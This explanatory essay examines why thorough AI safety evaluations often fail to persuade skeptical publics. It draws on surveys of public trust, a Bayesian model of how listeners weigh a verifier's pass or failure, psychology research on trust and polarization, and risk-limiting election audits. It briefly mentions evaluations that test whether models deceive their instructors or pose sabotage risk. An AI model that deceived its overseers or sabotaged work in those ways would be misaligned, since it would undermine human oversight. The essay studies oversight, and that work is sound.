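# Why thorough verification often fails to persuade skeptical publics about AI safety

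## What AI safety evaluations are and how far the public believes them

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, to find out what harm the system could do. Evaluators might check whether a chatbot will help someone plan a cyberattack, whether it deceives the people instructing it, or whether someone could steal the model from the developer's servers. Most of this work concerns "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Legislators, business customers and ordinary users mostly cannot run safety tests themselves, so they rely on other people's reports. Good testing does not guarantee that they will believe those reports. Surveys suggest that many Americans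 want the testing done but have little confidence in the people who might do it.

### Who does the testing, and what the public sees

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in a "system card", a document describing a model's behavior and risks. They know their systems better than anyone, but they also want to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe company safety teams under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

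A third-party evaluation is done by a body other than the developer, whoever pays for it. Some of these bodies are private. METR, a US nonprofit, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models. Others are part of governments. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic, both developers themselves, have also assessed each other's systems.

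Outside evaluators mostly test what a model can do and, increasingly, what it tends to do, such as whether it is inclined to deceive. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. They pay much less attention to who at the company decides that a model is safe enough to release, how well the company guards it, and what happens when an employee objects. Limited access also restricts what they can evaluate. At the end of 2025, most could only send the model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. A few, mainly government institutes, could see more, such as internal documents or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

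Even less information reaches the public. System cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often leave out how the tests were done. The contracts are usually confidential, and a developer that grants privileged access can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it is published. Results also go out of date quickly, because companies frequently update a system without inviting the evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that would carry out the audits it recommends, which is a possible conflict of interest, but anyone can check the complaint about missing detail by reading a few system cards.

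### Verification, assurance and trust

Verification means checking a claim against evidence in a way that could show the claim to be false. Suppose a developer states that its safeguards stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Spending two weeks trying to trick the model into answering would count as verification, because the attempt might succeed. Reading the company's policy on nerve agents would not, since the policy would be the same whether or not the safeguards worked. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of a system or its developer, and reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. In their usage, an audit can involve both. The verifier is the person or body that checks the claim and reports the result.

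Assurance is how much confidence a verifier intends its conclusion to give readers. It depends heavily on how much the verifier had to take on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI, ranging from a review of one system over a limited period, which relies on information from the company, to continuous checking thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best existing practice at the lowest level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Even the strongest outside evaluations at the start of 2026 therefore assumed that the developer was fairly honest, an assumption that skeptics of AI companies are unlikely to accept.

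A verifier can offer a great deal of assurance and still not be believed. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trustworthiness, which is whether a verifier deserves reliance, from trust, which is whether people do rely on it. Talk of "building trust" tends to confuse the two. A verifier cannot produce trust directly, because the listener gives or withholds it. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called trust "the response" and trustworthiness "what we have to judge."

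Trust does not always match trustworthiness. Professional investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents left their children exposed to measles because they wrongly believed the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease. On this view, the goal is well-placed trust rather than more trust. That includes refusing to believe a verifier who has not earned it, and AI tests have enough known weaknesses that some refusals are sensible. Better testing could not make trust unnecessary, because tests cannot provide proof. According to a University of Cambridge text on trust, people need trust only because guarantees are incomplete, and someone with proof can do without it.

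O'Neill says outsiders deciding whom to trust need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, but the untrustworthy have every reason to hide their failings in each. Audits and similar systems of accountability should help by supplying indirect evidence. Yet O'Neill notes that Britain and other countries spent two or three decades tightening accountability while polls generally recorded falling trust in the people subject to it. Some of that fall followed real malpractice. O'Neill blames the rest on evidence that only experts could use. For example, a medical consent form protects the hospital from liability, but the patient who signs it cannot follow it. The coincidence of tighter accountability and falling trust does not show that one caused the other, and O'Neill says researchers had strangely neglected to investigate the pattern.

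### What surveys have found

Americans widely support checking AI. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% said independent third parties should have to review the most powerful models. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. Democrats and Republicans differed by four points or less on both questions.

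People disagree about whom to believe. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Verasight correctly presents this as a two-to-one lead for the government, but 56% of respondents picked neither. The government and Anthropic were also in a public dispute over a new model at the time, so some respondents may have been taking sides; Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%. Respondents judged the companies' motives more harshly, with only 9% seeing the industry's proposals for regulation as genuine attempts to protect the public and 43% saying they mainly served the companies.

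Verasight also asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% named the government and 15% the companies. The wording differs from the question about Anthropic, so the comparison is loose, but it seems that many people would let the government decide without having much faith in its judgment. They could consistently want an elected authority to have the final say and still doubt what its experts report.

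An earlier survey found a similar gap. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. When asked whom they would trust most with such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government or no oversight.

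This result is limited evidence about trust in evaluators, because the question asked whom respondents would trust to "manage and operate" advanced AI, not whom they would trust to check it. Someone might want no government or company to operate a superhuman machine and still accept a safety inspector from either. The meaning of "none of the above" is also uncertain. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, and one of their results fits that reading: people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to name an institution, as one would expect of people with firmer views. But respondents who had considered every candidate and distrusted them all would naturally have chosen the same answer. The survey cannot separate these two groups, which would need quite different things from an evaluator.

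Public opinion is more mixed outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, posted July 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices. Aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than aiming at innovation. Having governments write the rules helped only about a quarter as much, and not in every country. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the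 United States preferred governments, Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference.

Writing rules is different from checking compliance, but one of Lundgren and Tallberg's secondary findings bears more directly on belief. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted how strongly a person supported regulating AI. Wanting oversight and trusting the overseers seem to be separate attitudes, which helps explain how the American figures can be consistent.

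Just Capital, a nonprofit that tracks how large companies meet public expectations, addresses the question of who should do the monitoring most directly in *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*. Its poll of 1,000 US adults on August 18, 2026 found no consensus. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration led with 23%, ahead of an industry coalition at 18% and an international board of industry experts at 13%, while 20% were not sure. (Just Capital attributes these figures to daily users of AI, but elsewhere gives the same 18% for all adults, which suggests that the figures describe the whole sample.) The poll used an online, non-random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and small differences between the options mean little.

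Just Capital also asked about slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Of all adults, 72% were in favor, but only 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in the models. So at least 17% of adults wanted more careful evaluation but did not expect it to increase their trust.

O'Neill's warning about trust polls applies to all of these surveys. Such polls record attitudes to a type of institution, but people routinely judge particular cases differently. Someone who is cynical about bank managers may rely completely on their own. None of the surveys, as published, presented respondents with an actual evaluation by a named body to test whether they believed it. The surveys establish that people start with little trust in those who verify AI, but polls of this kind cannot show how much trust a good evaluation could earn.

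### Two directions of doubt

Skeptics include people who doubt warnings that AI is dangerous, as well as people who doubt assurances that a model is safe. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a poll of more than 2,000 adults for the news outlet Politico, taken in September 2026 after a run of public warnings from AI leaders and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. About two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But 22% said the risk was very small or nonexistent, and 26% thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt.

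Landymore infers that the public largely accepts what the leaders tell it. The numbers support a weaker claim, since people can share a fear without having taken it from the industry. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published the same month, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of the sample must therefore have held both views.

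The same suspicion, that a company speaks for its own gain, can lead people to doubt either its assurances of safety or its warnings. Those who distrust assurances see a clean evaluation as a cover-up, while those who distrust warnings see a report that a new model is alarmingly good at hacking as an advertisement for a powerful product. Publishing bad news may therefore make a verifier more credible to the first group and less credible to the second.

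So far, little research has examined how verification affects public belief about AI. Much more exists on elections, vaccines and company accounts, where experts have long vouched for things that most people cannot check themselves. These fields are only partly comparable to AI. Election officials can recount paper ballots to establish the correct result, vaccine monitors can look for harm among millions of people already vaccinated, and accountants follow settled standards. An AI evaluator must judge what a fast-changing system might do in the future, with few agreed rules for doing so.

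## How a doubter weighs a verifier's verdict

Someone who cannot repeat a safety evaluation can only estimate how likely the verifier was to announce a pass even if the system were unsafe. A small probability model shows how much this estimate matters. The model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, so it describes a listener who reasons without error. Few real listeners do, but the model gives a baseline for how much disbelief a doubter could reach without any bias.

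### What a pass is worth

Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and a verifier is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable verifier passes every safe system, but it also passes an unsafe one with probability f, because even good tests miss things. An unreliable verifier passes every system, perhaps through incompetence or to please the developer. The listener cannot tell which kind of verifier this is, and assigns probability r to its being reliable.

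A safe system passes whoever does the checking. An unsafe system passes if a reliable verifier misses the danger, which has probability rf, or if the verifier is a rubber stamp, which has probability 1 − r. So:

P(pass | unsafe) = rf + (1 − r)

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A listener who gives a 30% chance of safety holds odds of 3 to 7. A report multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the system is safe divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. For a pass the ratio is:

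1 / (rf + 1 − r)

Better testing can push f towards zero, but the ratio then rises only to 1/(1 − r), so a pass cannot multiply the odds of safety by more than that. The limit is 10 for a listener who is 90% sure of the verifier and 1.25 for one who is 20% sure.

The same formula can be written in terms of the verifier's perceived reliability, which is how likely a listener thinks the verifier would be to report a problem if there were one. In this model, perceived reliability equals r(1 − f), and a pass multiplies the odds by 1 / (1 − perceived reliability). A pass therefore doesn't change the odds for a listener who thinks the verifier would never report a problem.

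The table follows listeners who all start with a 30% chance that the system is safe.

| Trust in the verifier before the pass (r) | Chance that a reliable verifier passes an unsafe system (f) | Belief that the system is safe, after the pass | Trust in the verifier, after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 79.7% | 73.4% |
| 50% | 5% | 44.9% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 45.9% | 23.5% |
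| 20% | 5% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 1% | 34.8% | 7.1% |

A pass raises a doubter's belief in safety from 30% to about 75% if their trust in the verifier is 90%, but only to about 35% if their trust is 20%. For the doubter with 20% trust, cutting the test's error rate from 5% to 1% adds about 0.2 percentage points, while raising trust to 50% without changing the test would add about 10. With a 5% error rate, trust must start at about 60% for a pass to raise belief from 30% to 50%. A laboratory that answers its critics by making its tests more thorough will therefore do less to persuade the most doubtful part of its audience than it would by increasing their trust in the verifier.

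The last column shows that a pass can lower trust in the verifier, because someone who expects the system to be unsafe also expects an honest verifier to fail it. In the example, a reliable verifier would announce a pass 33.5% of the time (30% for the safe systems, plus 5% of the remaining 70%), whereas a verifier that approves everything always would. The pass therefore reduces the doubter's trust from 20% to about 8%, and even the trusting listener's from 90% to 75%. If the verifier then passed another system that the doubter also rated at 30%, the doubter's trust would fall to about 3%. A verifier that only ever announces passes gradually loses the trust of anyone who thinks some of the systems are dangerous.

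### Where the model comes from

Philosophers have long studied how people revise their beliefs about a claim and its source together. In the best-known version, which Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. The model above instead assumes that reliable verifiers sometimes err and unreliable ones always say yes. The second assumption suits cases where people suspect the verifier of leaning towards approval.

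Ordinary people seem to reason somewhat like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people spontaneously revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the Bovens–Hartmann model directly, with sources that were independent or shared a background, and found support for it. Both sets of experiments used simple communications, not safety reports, so they support the direction of the model's predictions more than their exact values.

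Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, reach a very similar formula by a different route. They start from a list of conditions that Bayesian choices satisfy and drop one, which they call homogeneity. It requires that only the ratio between a signal's probabilities matter, not how rare the signal is overall. A person who satisfies the remaining conditions mixes the stated account of the evidence, with weight τ, and a private alternative account, with weight 1 − τ. If the stated account is the verifier's description of its test and the alternative is a rubber stamp, τ is r and the mixture is exactly the formula above.

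Their result explains why an unlikely message can undermine its source. When an email from a work acquaintance asks for money, the request is so improbable that a scam is the better explanation. Noor and Yang also show that incomplete trust produces a form of confirmation bias, even with no further error in the reasoning. Incomplete trust seems to be normal, since in an experiment by Hu that they cite, 95% of subjects behaved as though they were less than fully confident about how their evidence had arisen.

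### Bad news

If the verifier instead publishes a failure, the doubter's trust in it rises from 20% to 100%, because rubber stamps in this model never fail anything. The doubter's belief that the system is safe falls to zero. If the same verifier then passed a different system, which the doubter had also given a 30% chance of being safe, that estimate would rise to about 90%.

A reliable verifier passes 5% of unsafe systems, and a rubber stamp passes all of them. If a listener is 90% sure that a verifier is reliable, and a system it passed turns out to be unsafe, the listener's trust in it falls to about 31%. If the verifier had advertised a better test, with f at 1%, trust falls to about 8%, because that test should hardly ever have missed the problem.

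A verifier loses trust when it passes an unsafe system but doesn't gain as much when it correctly passes a safe one. Reliable verifiers and verifiers that approve everything both pass safe systems, so a correct pass leaves trust in the verifier where it was before the verdict. *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust* applies the same reasoning to personal reputations. Betrayal clearly marks someone as untrustworthy, while good conduct is a weaker signal because untrustworthy people also have reasons to behave well for a time.

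The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His evidence in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) came from a study in which people read 45 short statements about the running of a nuclear power plant and rated how far each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed the full set of ratings, on a scale from −7 to +7, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. Bad news was rated −4.73 on average and good news +3.07.

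Slovic's explanation was that bad events are specific and visible while good ones are vague, since nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. On the Bayesian account, it also matters that a badly run plant gets through most days without an accident. The items on the trust-building list fit this account quite well. Giving local people the authority to close the plant ranked first, and donating to local charities, which a careless operator could easily afford, ranked last.

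Still, the study asked for reactions to imaginary news about one unpopular industry, and the averages depend on which events the researchers chose. Later work has qualified the finding in several ways:

- **Prior attitudes.** Eiser and White describe an experiment that attributed the same events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. For the better-liked pharmaceutical companies the asymmetry reversed, and good news had the larger effect.
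- **Undecided people.** Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with clear views read events in line with them, but bad news still weighed more with people in the middle.
- **Earlier treatment.** *Trust and risk communication in high risk organizations* reports an experimental survey of 393 student nurses. Silence about risks at work reduced trust more than openness raised it. Later bad news then lowered trust among nurses who already had little, and later good news raised it only among those who already had plenty.
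- **First-hand experience.** Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 286 Chinese students play a game in which they could rely on a partner to share money. Bad outcomes outweighed good ones when players experienced them, though only at the edge of statistical significance. When players merely read a description, the two had similar effects.

The pharmaceutical result fits poorly with the simple model, in which a wrong pass greatly damages a trusted verifier's credibility. The model assumes that everyone accepts that the error happened. In practice, people hear about an error from a source, and those who like the industry may doubt that source. The asymmetry is probably real for people without strong views, but it is not universal, and the evidence does not support the popular idea that one mistake destroys trust permanently.

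Raising a false alarm can increase trust. Eiser and White had people rate events at a nuclear plant in which managers correctly or wrongly judged a situation to be safe or dangerous, and were either open or secretive about it. Openness had a large effect on trust, while being right had no significant effect overall. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents because of a faulty sensor gained trust, slightly more than managers who openly reported a real danger. Managers lost the most trust when they missed a danger and covered it up. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, call the gain from an honest mistake the "False Alarm Effect". The model would predict this effect, because a rubber stamp never raises an alarm, true or false. However, Eiser and White measured only single events, and they expect that repeated false alarms would reduce trust.

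### Relaxing the assumptions

The model is deliberately crude, and some of its sharper results soften when its assumptions change.

Even reliable verifiers sometimes give a safe system a failing verdict, so a failure doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. But if they fail one safe system in ten, a failure still lowers a listener's belief in safety from 30% to about 4%. The drop is the same whether the listener's trust in the verifier is 90% or 20%, because only reliable verifiers issue failures in the model.

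A rubber-stamp verifier might fail an occasional system to appear rigorous. If it failed one in twenty regardless of safety, a published failure would raise the doubter's trust from 20% to about 77%, instead of to 100%. The more staged failures doubters suspected, the less a published failure would raise their trust.

The model is reversed for people who distrust warnings more than assurances. They think an unreliable verifier is an alarmist that fails every system. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is dangerous and a 20% chance that the verifier is reliable. A failing verdict raises their estimate of the danger only to about 35%, just as a pass barely changed the estimate of someone who distrusts assurances. A pass, however, would prove that the verifier was not an alarmist.

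Extra testing by the same verifier does not lift the ceiling of 1/(1 − r), since a rubber stamp will pass the system every time, but adding independent verifiers can. Two independent verifiers, each with 20% trust, raise belief in safety from 30% to about 40%. Ten would raise it past 75%, but only if the doubter saw them as ten separate chances of honesty. Doubters who see one industry vouching for itself will count them as one. One verifier's error can also reduce trust in others. Eiser and White found that when one doctor or plant manager wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people also lost some trust in the profession.

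The model's most important assumption is that the verifier's reliability is unrelated to the system's safety, and that a pass is at worst uninformative. Under this assumption, a pass may barely reassure a doubter, but it can never make the doubter more afraid. Yet some doubters suspect that companies seek out a friendly verifier mainly when they have something to hide. Suppose that every unsafe system has a published pass from a rubber stamp, but only half of the safe ones do, because the other developers did not bother to ask for one. Two listeners who both start with a 30% chance that the system is safe, and who both reason correctly, can then move in opposite directions on hearing of a pass. A listener with 20% trust in the verifier lowers the chance of safety to about 24%, while one with 90% trust raises it to about 74%.

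### Motivated reasoning or reasonable distrust

Psychologists have usually explained such splits by motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach the conclusion they want. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge's 2006 study of political arguments is a standard reference, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that people protect beliefs that mark them as members of their group. If motivated reasoning is the main cause of disbelief in safety evaluations, making a verifier more trustworthy may do little to persuade doubters, since they will find another reason to reject a verdict they dislike. If the cause is instead reasonable distrust, doubters should respond to changes in the verifier.

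In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) explain when people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still move in opposite directions. They consider people who agree on how the evidence arises and differ only in their starting beliefs. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If it also depends on another fact they disagree about, such as whether the source is honest, their beliefs may diverge, though in simulations with randomly chosen probabilities this happened in only roughly 5% to 12% of cases.

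Jern and colleagues apply this to the most famous experiment on the subject, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side came away more convinced. This response can be reasonable, although it was usually judged irrational. Suppose Alice thinks the penalty deters crime, believes that most experts disagree, and expects researchers to find what they already believe. She then has a reason to dismiss the study that contradicts her as biased and accept the other. With the numbers that Jern and colleagues choose, Alice's confidence that the penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob doubts that it does, but he also believes that most experts disagree with him and expects the same bias from researchers. His confidence falls from 20% to about 12%.

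In a 1991 study by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became more confident that it was unsafe. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable will judge a plant by how well it contains them, while someone who thinks a safe plant has no breakdowns will see any breakdown as a bad sign. Readers could divide in the same way over an evaluator's report that it found a dangerous flaw in an AI system and the developer fixed it.

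Jern and colleagues acknowledge that these reconstructions show only that the participants could have been reasoning well, not that they were. They also leave aside Taber and Lodge's study, in which participants chose what to read and so did not all see the same evidence. *Rational Irrationality* fits similar models to experimental data on climate change, but an analyst who is free to pick people's hidden assumptions can make most reactions look rational. Noor and Yang object to this freedom and ask for a plausible explanation of why someone would hold those assumptions.

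Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that supplied the assumptions. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four fictional diseases were, then two contradictory test results for one patient. In one condition, the chart gave good reason to dismiss one of the results, so a correct reasoner would become more confident in the original diagnosis. When the researchers reminded participants that both tests could not be right, 43% did become more confident, against 22% in a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. People leaned towards the rational answer, but many did not reach it, and nobody had a political stake in the diseases.

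### Telling the two apart

Bayesian reasoning can help separate bias from distrust because it requires a person's current belief to equal the weighted average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. The doubter in the worked example expects a pass 87% of the time, which would raise belief in safety to 34.6%, and a failure 13% of the time, which would cut it to zero. The weighted average is 30%, where the doubter began. The doubter's small response to a pass is legitimate only because they would respond strongly to a failure.

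Researchers could test this by asking people how much they trust a verifier and what they would conclude from either verdict, then showing them one verdict at random. To be consistent, someone who dismisses a pass because "they pass everything" has to take a failure seriously. Ignoring both verdicts can also be consistent, if the person thinks the verifier guesses. But a person who dismisses whichever verdict is unwelcome, and changes the reason to suit, is showing bias. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) takes a related approach, using people's trust in news to identify motivated reasoning experimentally.

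Another warning sign is belief that moves against the evidence. In the death penalty experiment, some supporters read a study that supported deterrence and then one that opposed it. After the second study, their belief in deterrence grew slightly stronger, which the researcher-bias model does not predict. Lord and colleagues did not report how much answers varied, so this may have been chance.

Double counting is harder to spot because it differs from legitimate inference only in how much belief changes. A surprising pass can reasonably lower the doubter's trust in the verifier from 20% to 8% and raise their belief in safety from 30% to about 35%. If the doubter used the lowered trust to weigh the same pass again, they would count the surprise twice and end up with a belief of about 32%. Lord and colleagues saw something like this as their participants' real fault. They accepted that people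 may reasonably rate a study as weaker because its conclusion is implausible, but objected to using that rating to strengthen the belief that had produced it. Jern and colleagues reply that correct reasoning can also strengthen the belief, since a person who discounts one of two conflicting reports still has the evidence from the other.

People can often foresee which way their opinions will drift, for instance when they move among others with a particular ideology. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that such predictable change breaks the rule about averages, so the usual rational explanations of polarization cannot account for it. In *Rational Polarization*, however, he argues that predictable polarization can be rational and that the standard Bayesian assumptions are at fault. If he is right, a failed test would show that someone departs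 from the standard Bayesian model, but not whether they were being unreasonable.

Real cases also mix the two causes. Partisans who change their opinion of a public agency when a new president takes office may be following their party, or may have noticed that the agency has new leaders with new incentives. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a slight bias can grow into deep distrust through otherwise sound reasoning. People in their model never learn the truth directly, so they judge each source by how well its reports agree with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume is unbiased.

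Doubters' own reasoning is a poor guide on difficult subjects. Suppose a person judges sources by how well they agree with their own views, and those views have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfect source would then agree with that person at a correlation of 0.1, and a worthless one at zero. A political leaning that shifts the agreement by 0.05 moves a source halfway across that range. Gentzkow and colleagues find that people can come to trust biased sources on their own side more than accurate neutral ones, and grow overconfident in their own judgment.

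Few members of the public can directly judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so AI safety looks like a subject on which this could easily happen. A doubter might weigh each new evaluation exactly as the formula requires and still start from a value of r that a small bias had produced over many years. Showing that person a wider range of verifiers does not reliably help. In the model, seeing every source instead of one at a time sometimes reduces disagreement, sometimes leaves it unchanged and sometimes increases it, because people judge the additional sources by the same faulty standard.

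## What an audit establishes and what people take it to establish

The probability model assumed that the verifier and the listener had the same claim in mind, but verifiers usually answer a narrower question than the one the public is asking. Election audits show the difference clearly because statisticians have worked out exactly what a successful audit establishes.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

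Machines count most votes in the United States. Their software can have bugs or be hacked, so many states check the count against paper records. The most rigorous check is the risk-limiting audit. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) defines it as a procedure with a known minimum probability of correcting the reported outcome if that outcome is wrong. "Outcome" means who won, so an audit can succeed even if the totals are off by some votes, as they nearly always are.

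In the audits that Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe, officials first establish that the paper record is complete and that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. They also draw up a manifest, which lists every container and the number of ballots in it. Hand-marked ballots make the best record, since voters may never look at a slip that a machine prints.

Officials then set the risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. With a limit of 5%, the audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 95% of the time, whether the error came from a bug, a badly configured scanner or fraud.

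Next they draw ballots at random. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes how officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice 20 times in public and feed the digits into a random number generator. Anyone can rerun the generator to check the selection, and nobody can know in advance which ballots to tamper with. People then read the chosen ballots by eye. If the sample gives strong enough evidence for the reported winner, the audit stops. Otherwise they draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine result.

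Lindeman and Stark warn against reading the risk limit as the chance that the final result is wrong. That chance also depends on how plausible the result was before the audit. Someone who fully trusts the auditors but thought there was a 30% chance that the reported winner had won should be about 90% confident after a successful audit with a 5% limit. Someone who started at 90% should be about 99% confident.

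The risk limit is f in the earlier model, the probability that a reliable verifier passes something it should fail. Very few verifiers can guarantee an upper limit on f. But no sampling rule can create r, the listener's trust that the auditors are honest and the paper records are genuine.

### How many ballots are enough

The simplest risk-limiting audit is a ballot-polling audit, which works like an opinion poll of the ballots. The best-known method is BRAVO (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012). Suppose a machine count gives the winner of a two-candidate race 55% of the vote. The auditors start a running score at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (twice 0.55) for each sampled ballot for the winner and by 0.9 (twice 0.45) for each one for the loser. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05).

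The guarantee comes from the mathematics of gambling. If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so on average the score does not change. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars, and the same limit applies to the score. If the reported winner actually lost, the score is even less likely to reach 20.

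If the reported result is right, the score tends to climb. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, restate the BRAVO formula for the average number of ballots the auditors will need. For two candidates and no blank ballots, with s as the winner's share and α as the risk limit, it becomes:

average sample ≈ [ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [s ln(2s) + (1 − s) ln(2 − 2s)]

The denominator is the average amount each ballot adds to the logarithm of the score. The numerator is the total increase the logarithm needs, plus a small allowance for overshooting. At 55%, each ballot adds about 0.005 on average and the target is about 3, so the auditors need roughly 600 ballots.

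| Winner's share | Lead in percentage points | Average sample at a 5% risk limit | Share of 5 million ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 153 | 0.003% |
| 55% | 10 | 608 | 0.012% |
| 52% | 4 | 3,768 | 0.075% |
| 50.5% | 1 | 60,013 | 1.2% |

Ottoboni and colleagues give a shorter approximation, 2 ln(1/α)/m², where m is the lead as a fraction. It gives about 150, 600 and 59,900 ballots for leads of 20, 10 and 1 points, which closely match the longer formula's results. Because the lead is squared, halving it quadruples the number of ballots. Lindeman and Stark's examples use a 10% limit and give 120 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote and 480 at 55%, where the longer formula gives 119 and 469. Their procedure requires slightly more because it allows the winner's true share to be a point below the reported one.

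These are averages, and an unlucky draw can take much longer. For a 90% chance of finishing with the first sample, Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing two to four times the average. BRAVO can also work poorly when the reported winner is right but the reported share is wrong. If a machine count gave 60% to a candidate who really had 52%, the score would tend to fall, and the auditors would probably have to count every ballot to confirm a correct result. Partly to avoid this, Stark developed ALPHA, which adjusts to the ballots as auditors draw them.

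The number of voters does not appear in either formula. When 55% of ballots favor the winner, each random draw has a 55% chance of showing a vote for the winner, however many ballots were cast. The audit is like testing whether a coin is biased, where the number of tosses needed depends on how biased it is. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, a race with a 10-point lead needed a sample of about 2,000 ballots for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, whether that was 2% of 100,000 ballots, 0.2% of a million or 0.02% of ten million. The total number of ballots matters only when the sample would be a large part of it, as in a very close race in a small town.

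The samples can therefore look absurdly small. Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win, at a 10% risk limit, by looking at roughly 97 ballots.

### Why a sufficient sample looks careless

*Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) tested how people react to an election audit's sample size and level of certainty. In March 2021, the researchers described an imaginary election with about three million voters to 105 people in the United States. When told that officials would check a sample of ballots, 70% of participants said the audit would strengthen their confidence in the result. The researchers then told each participant how many ballots the auditors had checked, between 51 and 2,372 depending on the margin, and that the auditors were 99%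 certain of the outcome. After that, only 44% said the audit would strengthen their confidence, and 45% said it would not, up from 17%.

Before seeing the real number, participants named the smallest sample they thought acceptable. The median answer was 6.9% of all ballots, or around 200,000. Only 5 of the 83 people who gave a usable answer would have accepted the number the method required, and 12 wanted a full recount. Nearly everyone who ended up with a negative view said the sample was too small. A few said such a small sample showed that the authorities were not making a serious effort.

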